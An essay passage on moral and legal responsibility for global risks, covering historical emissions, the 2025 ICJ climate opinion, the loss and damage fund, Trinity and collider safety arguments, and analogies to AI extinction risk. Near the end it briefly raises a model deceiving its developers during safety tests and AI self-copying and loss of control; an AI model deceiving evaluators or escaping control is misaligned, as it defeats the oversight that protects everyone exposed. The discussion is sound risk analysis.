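Much of the carbon dioxide people emit stays in the air for centuries, so a country's total emissions over time matter more than its emissions this year. The table covers carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry since 1850. It combines rounded estimates from the Global Carbon Project, a network of scientists who track emissions, with figures from the 2022 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body.

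| | Share of emissions since 1850 | Share of people today |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 24% | 4% |
| European Union | 17% | 6% |
| China | 15% | 17% |
| India | 3% | 18% |
| Least developed countries | 0.4% | 14% |
| Small island developing states | 0.5% | 1% |

American emissions per person, based on today's populations, are about 200 times those of the least developed countries, a UN category that includes Bangladesh, Nepal and most of the poorest states in Africa.

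The shares depend somewhat on which emissions are counted. Including forest clearance lowers the American share to about a fifth and raises Brazil's and Indonesia's a lot. China's share is growing fast, and Foster (2025), in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, expects China to overtake the European Union and the United States.

The danger falls mostly on other people. The IPCC estimated that 3.3 to 3.6 billion people live in places that are highly vulnerable to climate change. Between 2010 and 2020, the death rate from floods, droughts and storms was 15 times as high in the most vulnerable regions as in the least vulnerable. Much of that gap comes from poor housing and weak warning systems, so rich countries can argue, often correctly, that economic growth is the best protection. But growth won't stop the sea from rising around the Marshall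 Islands, which are on average about two metres above sea level.

### Whether a tiny contribution can be wrong

In *It's Not My Fault* (2005), the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong imagines driving an inefficient car for fun. He argues that the drive harms nobody, because global warming would be just as bad without it. If he is right about every such drive, billions of drives can together cause a disaster even though each one harms nobody.

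John Broome disagrees in *Climate Matters* (2012), arguing that individuals have a duty of justice not to harm others by emitting greenhouse gases. Suppose the harm comes in steps, with each extra million tonnes of carbon dioxide killing one more person. A drive that emits ten kilograms almost certainly kills nobody, but it has a 1 in 100 million chance of completing the next million tonnes. The expected harm is therefore a hundred-millionth of a death, the same as if the death were divided equally among 100 million drives. By Broome's rough estimate, the lifetime emissions of a typical person born in a rich country in 1950 will deprive other people of more than six months of healthy life in total.

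Broome thinks this harm is unjust, unlike some other small harms, because emitters cause it for their own benefit, don't compensate the victims, and could easily cause less of it. The harm also goes mostly one way, so it isn't the fair exchange of risks that Hansson has in mind. Broome proposes that people offset their emissions by paying to keep as much carbon out of the air as they put in.

Even people who agree with Sinnott-Armstrong about the Sunday drive should hesitate to excuse a government. Governments set fuel taxes, license oil fields and approve power stations, so their decisions affect millions of drives at once, and 24% of the world's emissions is not plausibly a negligible amount.

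### Who should pay

Some emissions are much easier to give up than others. In *Subsistence Emissions and Luxury Emissions* (1993), Henry Shue argues that it would be unfair to make poor people cut emissions they need to live on, such as methane from rice paddies, so that rich people can keep emitting for pleasure. Requiring every country to cut by the same percentage would do this.

In *Cosmopolitan Justice, Responsibility, and Global Climate Change* (2005), Simon Caney finds several problems with the obvious rule that polluters should pay for the damage they cause. Many of the polluters are dead, many did not know they were doing harm, and others are too poor to pay.

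Ignorance of the harm excuses only part of past emissions. According to the IPCC, 42% of the carbon dioxide that people emitted between 1850 and 2019 dates from 1990 onwards, when governments already had the panel's first report. AI companies can't claim ignorance, since their own safety frameworks describe the catastrophes they are trying to avoid.

One could instead charge people alive today for the wealth they inherited from past pollution. Caney replies with a puzzle from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Without the industrial revolution, different people would have met and had different children, so hardly anyone now alive would exist. It is then hard to claim that industrialisation made any living person better off than they would otherwise have been.

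The main alternative to the polluter-pays principle is ability to pay, under which the richest pay most, whatever they emitted. Caney combines the two principles in *Climate Change and the Duties of the Advantaged* (2010). On his view, polluters pay for their own emissions unless this would push them into poverty, and the wealthy cover the rest, starting with those whose wealth came about unjustly.

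The choice matters to exposed populations because, if countries owe according to their ability to pay, those populations have no special complaint against whoever endangered them. Two equally rich countries would owe the same even if one had emitted ten times as much as the other. Bangladesh could ask for help, as it might after an earthquake, but it could not claim compensation from the largest emitters for having caused the harm.

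### Whether poor countries have already been repaid

Life expectancy in Bangladesh has risen from the forties in 1960 to over seventy today. Antibiotics, vaccines and high-yielding crops account for much of the increase, and they came largely from science and industry that ran on fossil fuels. If industrialisation added 25 years to the average Bangladeshi's life and climate change shortens it by one or two, she seems to have benefited overall.

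Shue answers this in *Global Environment and International Inequality* (1999) by pointing out that, apart from a little aid, rich countries charged for what they passed on, and many poor countries went into debt to buy it. A shop that sells someone medicine at full price doesn't earn the right to dump waste in her garden. This reply is strong for tractors and turbines but weaker for knowledge, which often spread free of charge. Poor countries supplied some of that knowledge themselves. Researchers in Dhaka and Calcutta did much of the work on oral rehydration solution, a cheap mixture of sugar, salt and water that has saved millions of children from dying of diarrhoea.

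A case from Seana Shiffrin's *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm* (1999) shows why giving people a benefit may not settle whether they were wronged. A rich man flies over an island dropping gold cubes worth $5 million each, and one of them breaks a man's arm. The injured man keeps the gold and may well be glad of it. But he can still complain that nobody asked him, and the rich man still owes him an apology and probably medical care.

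The argument from benefits has three other weaknesses. Those who gained and those who lose are often different people, and a child who drowns in a flood gets nothing from her neighbour's longer life. Past benefits also don't justify emissions that emitters could now avoid cheaply. And if Parfit's puzzle means we can't charge rich people for an inheritance, it also means we can't charge Bangladeshis, who wouldn't exist without industrialisation either.

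Benefits can still reduce what someone owes. If a country gives away a vaccine, it seems fair to count that in its favour when working out compensation. But that doesn't entitle the country to decide on its own how much danger the vaccine justifies.

### From one smelter to the whole atmosphere

In 2019, 27 law students at the University of the South Pacific in Vanuatu began a campaign to find out what the law already required of emitters. They lobbied Pacific governments to take the question to the International Court of Justice, and in March 2023 the UN General Assembly referred it to the court. According to Health Policy Watch's *UN Backs Landmark ICJ Climate Crisis Ruling, Defying US and Petrostates*, 96 states and 11 international organisations took part, a record for an advisory case.

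The United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), issued unanimously on 23 July, answers the General Assembly's questions about what states must do to protect the climate from greenhouse gases and what legal consequences they face if they fail and cause significant harm. Advisory opinions aren't binding, but they often interpret rules that are.

Some states argued that the climate treaties had replaced older, more general duties. The judges held that both apply. This matters most for countries such as the United States, which left the Paris Agreement in January 2026. Foster points out that the United States is still subject to customary law, the unwritten law that arises from what states do and accept as binding.

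The most important of these older duties is the no-harm rule, which requires a state to prevent activities on its territory from causing significant harm beyond it. The rule goes back to a dispute over a lead and zinc smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, whose sulphurous fumes damaged farms and forests in Washington State. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, which ended in 1941, the tribunal held that no state may let anyone use its territory to injure another by fumes when the consequences are serious and the evidence is "clear and convincing". Canada paid $428,000 in all. The facts were simple because the fumes came from one smelter in one valley, and farmers could point to their dead crops.

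The International Court of Justice then widened the rule in stages. In 1949 it held Albania responsible for mines in its waters that damaged British warships, because a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, it extended the duty to cover harm to areas that no state controls, such as the high seas. In a 2010 case about a pulp mill on the river between Argentina and Uruguay, it held that a state must use "all the means at its disposal" to avoid significant damage to another state's environment.

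In 2025, some states argued before the Court that the rule covers only pollution that crosses a border directly, and not greenhouse gases, which mix throughout the atmosphere and harm everyone a little. The judges relied on their 1996 opinion to reject this argument and found that the rule applies to global harm too.

They also held that the duty begins as soon as there is a risk of significant harm. Jutta Brunnée notes in *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025) that some of the Court's earlier judgments had seemed to require actual harm. Ignacio-Pinto did require it in his 1973 dissent. For exposed populations, this may be the most useful sentence in the opinion, because a duty that began only after damage couldn't protect anyone from extinction.

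### How much care a state has to take

The Court judges compliance with the no-harm rule by due diligence, a standard of conduct. A state complies if it takes every reasonable precaution and breaks the rule if it takes too few, whether or not harm results.

Due diligence requires a state to pass suitable laws and enforce them, look for the relevant science, and assess the likely effects of especially significant projects. Sometimes it must also notify and consult other states. The more probable and serious the harm, the more care the state must take. That resembles an expected-value calculation, but the judges gave no formula and no maximum acceptable risk. Scientific uncertainty does not justify waiting, because a state fails in its duty if it disregards "plausible indications" of a risk.

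The judges called the standard for climate change "stringent", partly because the science leaves no serious doubt about the danger. They expect more of states with more money and expertise, and they take past emissions into account. This is close to Caney's combination of polluter pays and ability to pay, although the Court declined to treat "polluter pays" as part of the applicable law. Foster adds that the judges placed countries on a spectrum instead of sorting them into developed and developing, so a country's duties grow as it gets richer. Judge Xue, who is Chinese, disagreed with this approach.

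Companies and households produce most emissions, and some states argued that governments aren't responsible for what private parties do. The judges answered that a government is responsible for its own failure to regulate them. Licensing new oil exploration or subsidising fossil fuels may also be a breach.

The judges also said that each state must answer for its own conduct, even when others contributed to the harm, and that an injured state can pursue one wrongdoer without pursuing the others. Brunnée thinks this defeats the argument that any one country's emissions are too small to matter. Foster is more cautious, because the Court normally won't decide a case if it would first have to rule on the rights of a state that isn't taking part.

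### Who can complain, and what they can get

A state that wants compensation has to show a "sufficiently direct and certain" causal link between the breach and its own loss. In the United Nations text, the judges divide this into two questions: whether climate change caused the event or trend, and how much of the damage comes from the accused state. Scientists can often answer the first, but the second needs evidence in each case. The judges rejected both the argument by some states that causation is impossible to prove for climate change and the argument by others that courts should presume it.

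In exceptional cases, a court may award a lump sum when the extent of the damage is uncertain. Foster cites the precedent of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which sought about $13 billion from Uganda for its conduct in a war. The Court awarded $325 million, or 2.5%. Foster suggests that a state suing over climate change might prudently hope for a declaration that it was wronged, an inexact lump sum, or both.

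A state that only wants the breach to stop faces less demanding rules. The judges held that the duty to protect the climate is an *erga omnes* obligation, which each state owes to the international community as a whole. Any state may therefore complain of a breach, even if it has suffered no special injury. Such a state can demand that the wrongdoer stop and make reparation to the victims, but it can't claim money for itself.

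Any state may now complain because everybody shares the danger, which is almost the reverse of the 1960 ruling against Linus Pauling. But only states gain this right, and they still need a court with jurisdiction over the state they accuse.

Individuals have to rely mainly on human rights treaties, and the Court left open whether these protect them from other states' emissions. The judges agreed that climate change can impair the rights to life and health, and that states must take measures to protect them. But the main treaty on civil and political rights covers people within a state's territory and subject to its jurisdiction. The Court has read this to include people abroad whom a state controls, for example under military occupation. A farmer in Bangladesh isn't under American control in that sense, even if American emissions cause her fields to flood. The judges said they "need not determine"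 when a state exercises jurisdiction abroad.

Human rights bodies disagree about whether a state has obligations to people abroad whom its emissions harm. In 2021 the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child accepted that a state can have jurisdiction over such children, but it dismissed the case before it because the children hadn't first tried national courts. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights refused to hear six young Portuguese people's complaints against 32 other countries because they weren't under those countries' jurisdiction. On the court's view, people have human rights claims over emissions only against their own government, and the governments of the poorest countries usually did least to cause the problem.

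### What states have done with the opinion

Vanuatu returned to the General Assembly to seek a resolution supporting the opinion. The United States pressed Vanuatu to withdraw the text, according to Internazionale's *Obbligati ad agire* (2026). The Jordan Times' *UN members reinforce nations' climate change obligations* reports that pressure from large emitters led to a milder version. The resolution passed on 20 May 2026 by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Iran, Israel, Belarus, Liberia and Yemen voted against.

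According to IISD's *UN Initiates Follow-up to ICJ Opinion on Climate Change*, the US delegate argued that the resolution treated a non-binding opinion as if it created binding duties, and that such a broad rule would interfere with each state's right to run its own energy policy. The opinion is non-binding, but that doesn't refute the judges' account of customary law, which binds states whether or not a court has described it. The resolution, which is also non-binding, asks the UN Secretary-General for a report in 2027 on improving compliance, and the Assembly will return to the subject in 2028.

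National courts have moved faster. Internazionale reports that judges have already cited the opinion, including in a ruling that the Dutch government was doing too little to protect the people of Bonaire. Bonaire is a Caribbean island, so the ruling is a victory for people far from where most of the emissions came from. But the island is part of the Netherlands and its Dutch citizens vote in Dutch elections, so the ruling isn't a victory for people without a vote in the country they accuse.

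The opinion made less headway at COP31, the UN climate conference that ended in Antalya, Turkey, on 22 November 2026. Vanuatu's climate minister, Ralph Regenvanu, asked for a closing agreement that welcomed it, according to PINA's *ICJ Advisory Opinion must guide COP31* (2026), but the conference ended without one. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the European Union for insisting on a reference to the transition away from fossil fuels. Their publisher campaigns for developing countries, many of which were willing to accept the text without that reference. But Vanuatu, one of the most exposed countries, had also asked for faster progress on fossil fuels.

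### What the loss and damage fund has paid

After years of pressure from vulnerable countries, governments agreed at the 2022 climate conference to create a fund for damage that poor countries can't prevent or adapt to. The fund is the closest thing to compensation that vulnerable countries have won. The states that put it into operation in 2023 were careful not to admit that they owed anything. Contributions are voluntary, and the International Court of Justice found that states didn't intend to base them on legal responsibility.

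By 13 May 2026, 27 contributors had pledged $822 million to the fund, according to Loss and Damage Collaboration's *From plans to action*. They had signed agreements for $592 million of this and paid $456 million, and some of the rest isn't due until 2028. Most of the pledges date from the fund's first weeks. Climate Funds Update (2026) counts about $661 million in pledges from the 2023 conference and about $144 million from the following two years.

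These sums are tiny compared with the damage. Scoop's *Developing Countries Decry "Problematic" Loss And Damage Finance Gap* (2025) reports that developing countries' representatives on the fund's board put the need at around $395 billion for 2025 alone. At that figure, all the money paid in would cover about ten hours of the year's losses. The representatives have an interest in a high figure, but even if theirs is ten times too high, the money would cover only about four days. Divided among the 3.3 billion or more people in highly vulnerable places, it comes to about 14 cents each.

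Little or none of the loss and damage fund's money has reached affected communities. ActionAid USA's *Starved for Resources* (2026) said in July that the fund had still paid them nothing, and largely blamed arrangements at the World Bank, which hosts it. The fund has set aside $250 million for its first round of grants, while requests total up to $3 billion, according to Eco-Business' *Loss and damage fund faces US$2.8bn gap as first projects move ahead*.

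After floods in Nepal and China in late August 2026, the fund's board took until 22 October to hold its first extraordinary meeting, where it provisionally set aside $21.6 million. Fill The Fund's *FRLD Responds to Nepal Floods* (2026) puts Nepal's recovery needs at $4.71 billion, so the money would cover less than half of one per cent of them. At COP31, developing countries asked for a faster procedure and for a text calling on rich countries to contribute much more. Hong (2026), in *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance*, reports that the final text mentions the faster procedure only indirectly and drops even a milder line about the importance of adequate resources.

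Separately from the loss and damage fund, governments have set a goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, from public and private sources, to help developing countries cut emissions and adapt. That money pays for projects and does not compensate for past losses. Donors to the fund accepted that poor countries need help but not that those countries have a right to it, so each donor decides how much to give.

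### What changes when the risk comes from AI

If judges can apportion responsibility for climate change among nearly 200 emitting states, they could do the same for AI risk among two or three states and a handful of companies. But an AI developer can argue that a rival would have created the same risk anyway. Emitters lack this excuse, because a tonne of carbon dioxide adds to the damage whatever anyone else emits. If one company stops training a model and a rival builds much the same one three months later, stopping may have protected almost nobody. By Broome's method, the first company's expected contribution to the harm would then be small.

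The excuse works only if the rival would carry on anyway, and each company that uses it gives the others a reason to carry on. The International Court of Justice's approach also avoids the problem, because a state must take care over activities on its own territory even if another state is careless.

Climate damage builds up over decades, which gives people time to measure it, change course and rebuild. Loss of control over an AI system might leave no such time. Compensation has been feeble for climate change and would be useless after extinction. Exposed populations would therefore have to rely on states demanding that the wrongdoer stop, which any state can do under an *erga omnes* duty. The Court developed these rules for the environment, so whether such a duty covers AI is a separate legal question.

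The probability of an AI catastrophe is also much less certain. The judges could demand stringent care over emissions because the IPCC had decades of measurements behind it, while forecasts of AI catastrophe vary widely. AI-building states must still take precautions, because severity counts as well as probability and states may not ignore plausible indications of a risk. But the uncertainty gives them room to argue that much weaker precautions are enough.

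The states building frontier AI may also have a better claim than emitters do that the benefits justify the risk. Shue's distinction between luxury and subsistence emissions suggests how to test that claim. A nurse in Malawi who wants help with a diagnosis may need only an existing model, and using it doesn't require anyone to train a more dangerous one. If most of what poor countries need from AI is like this, its benefits to them don't justify the risk of training more dangerous models. The case for building the next model is much stronger if it is needed to cure malaria, provided that its owners don't charge Malawi the full price for the cure.

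## The first atomic test and particle colliders as small risks to the whole world

Unlike the damage from fallout and greenhouse gases, extinction from AI would come all at once or not at all. Physicists faced a possible danger of that kind at the first atomic test in 1945 and when they built powerful particle colliders around 2000. Both times, nearly everyone who could judge the danger also wanted the experiment to go ahead.

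### The fear of igniting the air

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, tested one in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. Some of its physicists had worried that this test, code-named Trinity, might ignite the whole atmosphere. The bomb worked by splitting plutonium nuclei, but its heat might also fuse nuclei of nitrogen, which makes up most of the air. If the energy from that fusion made the next layer of air hot enough to fuse as well, the reaction could spread around the world.

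Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller explained in a report dated August 1946 why a nuclear explosion wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. For each temperature, they compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would release with the energy that the hot air would lose, mainly as radiation from its electrons. A reaction dies out if it loses energy faster than it produces it. Where they lacked measurements, they assumed the worst, for instance that almost any close collision between two nitrogen nuclei would cause a reaction. The losses were still larger at every temperature. The margin was narrow at around 100 billion degrees, but heating enough air to that temperature would have required completely fissioning more than a thousand tonnes of material, and the Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

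The report's conclusion is less confident. The three physicists couldn't rule out the reaction spreading in some more complicated way, and they wrote that the complexity of their argument and the lack of good experiments "makes further work on the subject highly desirable". Häggström presents this as the state of knowledge when the test went ahead, but the report came 13 months after Trinity. The wartime calculations were probably similar. Teller told a colleague in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test, when physicists had to extrapolate further from what they knew. At Trinity, James Conant, a senior official on the project, saw a much longer flash than he expected and briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

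The best-known figure for the risk comes from Arthur Compton, who directed the project's laboratory in Chicago. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview in which he said he would have stopped the test if the chance of global catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that calculations had put it slightly lower.

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced the figure of three in a million. The 1946 report gives no probability. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical physicists, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up and that it was "far, far too large". But Compton apparently never corrected Buck, so Kent infers that three in a million was roughly the highest risk Compton would accept. With about 2.3 billion people alive in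 1945, a risk of that size to everyone is an expected loss of some 7,000 lives. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a much stricter remark from Compton, that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to run any chance of ending humanity. The remark and the three-in-a-million limit contradict each other if both are taken literally.

The project's leaders asked nobody outside it whether the risk was acceptable, and could hardly have done so without revealing the bomb during the war. By March 1946 the war was over, and the American military was preparing to explode a bomb under water at Bikini. The physicist Percy Bridgman wrote to Bethe that this might ignite the sea. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but warned that outsiders would see very little justification for even a tiny risk of such a catastrophe, and might turn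 against science if they learned of it later. The military carried out the test that July.

### Strangelets, black holes and cosmic rays

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which started up in 2000 at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. Some people feared that it would make a *strangelet*, a tiny lump of matter containing strange quarks as well as the two kinds of quark in ordinary nuclei. Such matter might be more stable than ordinary matter. If a strangelet had a negative charge, it would attract nuclei, turn them into strange matter and keep growing until it had consumed the Earth. A positively charged one would repel nuclei and do no harm. Physicists generally find the theoretical arguments against dangerous strangelets convincing.

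The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which the European research organisation CERN runs near Geneva, raised a different fear. In 2001 theorists worked out that if space has extra hidden dimensions, the LHC might have enough energy to make microscopic black holes. Stephen Hawking's theory predicts that these would evaporate almost instantly, but nobody has observed this. A black hole that didn't evaporate might sink into the Earth and slowly absorb it.

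The main evidence that colliders are safe comes from cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space. They have been hitting the Moon for 4.5 billion years, many of them with more energy than any collider can produce. If such collisions could create something capable of destroying a planet or moon, the Moon should have been destroyed long ago.

This assumes that the two kinds of collision are alike, but their debris can move at very different speeds. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, the debris moves fast and might fly straight through. In a collider, two beams meet head on, so the debris can be slow enough to stay inside the Earth. In 1999 a team at CERN avoided this problem by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. If those collisions produced dangerous strangelets, stars would eventually absorb them and be destroyed, and astronomers would see more exploding stars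 than they do. For black holes, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano pointed in 2008 to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which have survived even though they are dense enough to stop a fast-moving black hole.

For years physicists overlooked another assumption, that a history without such disasters is evidence of low risk. Observers could exist only on planets that had survived, so they would see such a history even if disasters were common. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) reports that Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected for this in 2005 and still found a risk below one in a trillion a year. By then RHIC had been running for five years, and the argument for its safety had been flawed.

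### How small is small enough

In 1999, Brookhaven asked four physicists to study the danger. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), they concluded that theory "firmly excluded" a strangelet disaster, and they saw no reason for delay. They also calculated from the Moon's survival that, on their most cautious assumptions, the chance of RHIC destroying the Earth during its ten-year life was at most about 1 in 10,000. They said this left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, they refined the figure to 1 in 100,000 and withdrew the reassurance, but Brookhaven still had the original version on its website in 2003.

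A ceiling is only an upper limit on the risk, and Kent accepts that the true risk is zero if current theory is right. But if physicists offer the ceiling alone as reassurance, he thinks we should ask whether we would go ahead if the risk really were that high. The CERN team's main ceiling for RHIC was 1 in 50 million. A risk that high would mean 120 expected deaths among the six billion people then alive. No government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and Brookhaven's revised ceiling would mean 60,000 expected deaths.

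Alvaro de Rújula, who led the CERN team, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. An *ex ante* contractualist might agree, since nobody's risk is more than 1 in 50 million. But this would treat a danger to one person as no less serious than the same danger to everyone, which few safety regulators would accept.

Kent then worked out what limit would be consistent with existing policy. British guidelines on nuclear waste aimed to keep the chance of an accident that might kill about five people below one in a million a year. Scaling this up to the world's population gives a limit for extinction of about 1 in 10¹⁵ a year. If we also count everyone who could live over the next billion years, the limit falls to about 1 in 10²² a year.

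The standard for nuclear waste is a strict starting point, and Kent allows that the benefits of physics might justify a looser limit. Some people involved in collider policy preferred an "asteroid test", which accepts an artificial extinction risk if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, roughly one in a billion a year. Kent replies that we wouldn't let an industry kill 10,000 unwilling people a year just because everyone dies eventually. That seems right, especially since we are also trying to reduce the risk from asteroids. Whatever the limit should be, he sensibly recommends that society agree on it well before anyone plans to run the experiment, and that people with no stake in the experiment help judge whether it meets the limit.

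### When the calculation may be wrong

Limits this low run into the problem that scientists make mistakes. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent points out that even a one-in-a-million chance of error is "far from negligible" when the error could end the world. Ord and colleagues turned this into a general argument. A safety report tells us the chance of disaster if its argument is sound, but what we want to know is the chance of disaster overall:

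P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, so we give it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw. Disaster is unlikely even if the argument is flawed, so we put that chance at 1 in 1,000 too. Multiplying the two gives a one in a million chance that the argument is flawed and disaster occurs, which makes the overall risk about a thousand times the report's figure.

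An estimate of 1 in 1,000 for the chance of a serious flaw is, if anything, too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. The CERN team's strangelet paper has about 30 steps, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give an overall chance of about 0.3%. Physicists also made this kind of mistake with Castle Bravo, the bomb test that contaminated the Marshall Islands. It released 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight because the bomb's designers had overlooked how one form of lithium would react.

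Ord and colleagues suppose that society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC and that the safety argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster if the argument is flawed would then have to be below 0.15%. They think it would be overly bold to assume this without a substantive argument.

This is the weakest part of their case, because they admit that we have very little idea what that chance is. A mistake in the proof that a bridge will stand doesn't make the bridge fall, and most flawed arguments for the safety of ordinary things still have true conclusions. If the chance of disaster given a flaw is one in a billion, the report's figure hardly changes. So the argument doesn't show that a collider is dangerous, but it does give us good reason to distrust extremely small risk estimates, such as the risk of less than 1 in 10⁴⁰ that Mangano mentioned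 in a talk, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017).

A safety case is more reliable when it rests on several independent arguments, because all of them would have to be wrong for the experiment to be dangerous. Giddings and Mangano argued first that black holes made in a collider would evaporate. Any that didn't would probably keep an electric charge, and the Earth would already have stopped charged black holes made by cosmic rays, without harm. Even stable, uncharged black holes, if they were dangerous, would have destroyed stars we can still see. Ord and colleagues also recommend a "red team" of experts to argue that the experiment is dangerous.

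### Suing to stop the end of the world

In March 2008 Walter Wagner, a retired nuclear safety officer in Hawaii, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish journalist, sued to stop the LHC. They relied on a law that requires American agencies to study the environmental effects of major federal actions. Legal Planet's *Can NEPA save the world?* (2009) puts the American contribution to the collider at $531 million, less than a tenth of the cost. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii held that this share was too small to bring the project under the law. She added that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but suggested it belonged in politics.

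In August 2010, an appeals court upheld the dismissal. *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court* (Zyga, 2010) reports that Wagner had failed to show a "credible threat of harm". The court added that the United States didn't control CERN, so an order against the American government wouldn't have stopped the collider (ruling reproduced in part in Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court*, 2010). Linus Pauling had lost his case against nuclear tests partly because he shared the danger with everyone, and Wagner had the additional problem of suing the wrong defendant.

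CERN, the right defendant, was almost impossible to sue. Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, describes how a Swiss court dismissed a similar suit because a treaty gives CERN immunity, while the European Court of Human Rights sent a short email refusing to intervene and gave no reasons. CERN then had 20 member states, all European, and only their representatives could vote, deciding most questions by simple majority.

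Johnson, a law professor, thinks courts should be willing to hear such cases. American judges occasionally forbid conduct just because it is dangerous. In 1946 an appeals court sided with a railway that wanted to stop a coal company from mining under a mountain, because a landslide might hit a passenger train. The judges accepted that this was improbable but wrote that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Taken literally, that principle would also forbid running a railway, but the ruling shows that a court can stop a dangerous activity before anyone dies.

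It is less clear how a judge would decide. Almost every expert witness in the LHC case would have feared either damage to their career or the destruction of the planet. Cost-benefit analysis doesn't settle the question either. Richard Posner, a federal judge, calculated that RHIC would leave the world $100 million worse off, using a one-in-a-million chance of disaster over ten years and a value of $50,000 per life. Johnson changed the value of a life to $35,000, raised the guess at RHIC's scientific benefits from $250 million to $350 million a year, and got a gain of $1.1 billion.

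Johnson suggests that judges should look at the scientists as well as the science. Judges could ask how new the theory is, how easily a mistake could have slipped in, whether the group discourages dissent, and who stands to gain. The LHC does badly on some of these questions. In 1999 physicists argued that colliders were too weak to make black holes, and after 2001 they argued that any black holes would evaporate. In 2008, after a leading theorist had questioned evaporation, CERN turned to the evidence from stars. Everyone who wrote the two main papers on black holes at the LHC had ties to CERN. Johnson compares this to a drug company that relies on its own employees to declare a drug safe.

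A conflict of interest doesn't make an argument wrong, and a judge who stopped every experiment whose safety report came from insiders would stop a lot of harmless science. Johnson thought the odds of disaster were slim and took no position on whether to stop the LHC. But his questions are useful to people who bear a risk and can't check the equations, because an outsider can investigate them.

### AI has no cosmic-ray argument

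Cosmic rays have caused collisions similar to those in colliders for billions of years, and the Moon has survived them. AI has no comparable safety record. Earlier models provide little evidence about safety, because the worry is about what more capable ones will do. Testing can't cover every situation, and Häggström adds that a capable enough model might deceive its developers during the tests. He compares the end of the 1946 report with OpenAI's conclusion that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources without help. OpenAI also called for further research when it released the model.

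The other difference is the size of the risk. CERN's physicists thought the danger from the LHC was essentially zero, while some of the people building AI think the danger from AI is large. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which may include outcomes short of extinction. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, spoke that year of a 20% chance of annihilation. Both figures are guesses, but even the 0.38% from the more optimistic forecasters is over a thousand times Compton's limit.

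*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the use of such guesses. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 had no large statistical trials to rely on either, and when doing nothing is also a choice, decision-makers have to use rough expert judgement. The paper also responds to the worry that we could never do anything if tiny probabilities of enormous harm counted. Whether or not that worry is sound in general, the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny.

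The argument about flawed calculations matters little for a 20% risk, since allowing for error could raise or lower the figure, but it would matter a great deal if a developer produced a mathematical guarantee for an AI system. Suppose a computer-checked proof puts the chance of catastrophe below one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the world model it relies on omits something important, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if so. The real risk is then about 1 in 10,000. A specification with a very low risk limit would therefore need several independent arguments, and people abroad would have good reason to want their own experts to check them.

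For now, the people closest to AI tend to propose their own limits, as Compton did. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working at OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that he would accept a 2% risk of extinction from continued AI development, because AI might also save us from other dangers. This is more than 6,000 times Compton's figure. Häggström adds that applying such a limit to each new model separately would be a mistake. If every release carried a 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases, so a limit has to cover all companies' models combined.

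## Whether people abroad have a stronger claim than citizens of the building states

An American who thinks Aaronson's 2% is far too high can vote for a member of Congress who agrees, or campaign for a stricter state law, while a Peruvian who thinks the same can do very little. This difference is the main reason to think that people abroad have a special claim on the limits for AI risk, but it's easy to overstate what it shows. They might have the same claim as citizens, a stronger one, or a right to something specific, such as a veto, and each of these needs more argument than the one before.

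### Six premises and three conclusions

1. Anyone who exposes other people to a serious risk of death owes them a justification.
2. Companies that develop frontier AI, and the governments that let them, expose everyone on Earth to such a risk.
3. Endangering someone is equally serious wherever that person lives.

If these are true, people abroad have as strong a claim as citizens of the building states. Whoever sets a risk limit must be able to justify it to both groups.

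4. Compared with citizens of the building states, people abroad have less power over the developers, a smaller and less certain share of the gains, less chance of collecting tax or damages from the firms, and less ability to protect themselves.
5. When two people face the same risk, the one with less power over it and less to gain from it has the stronger complaint.

Adding these gives people abroad a *stronger claim*.

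6. A particular remedy would make up for something people abroad lack, and would not leave them or others worse off overall.

Adding this premise gives them a *claim to that remedy*. The premise needs a separate argument for each remedy, because it could easily hold for information but not for a veto.

### The case for an equal claim

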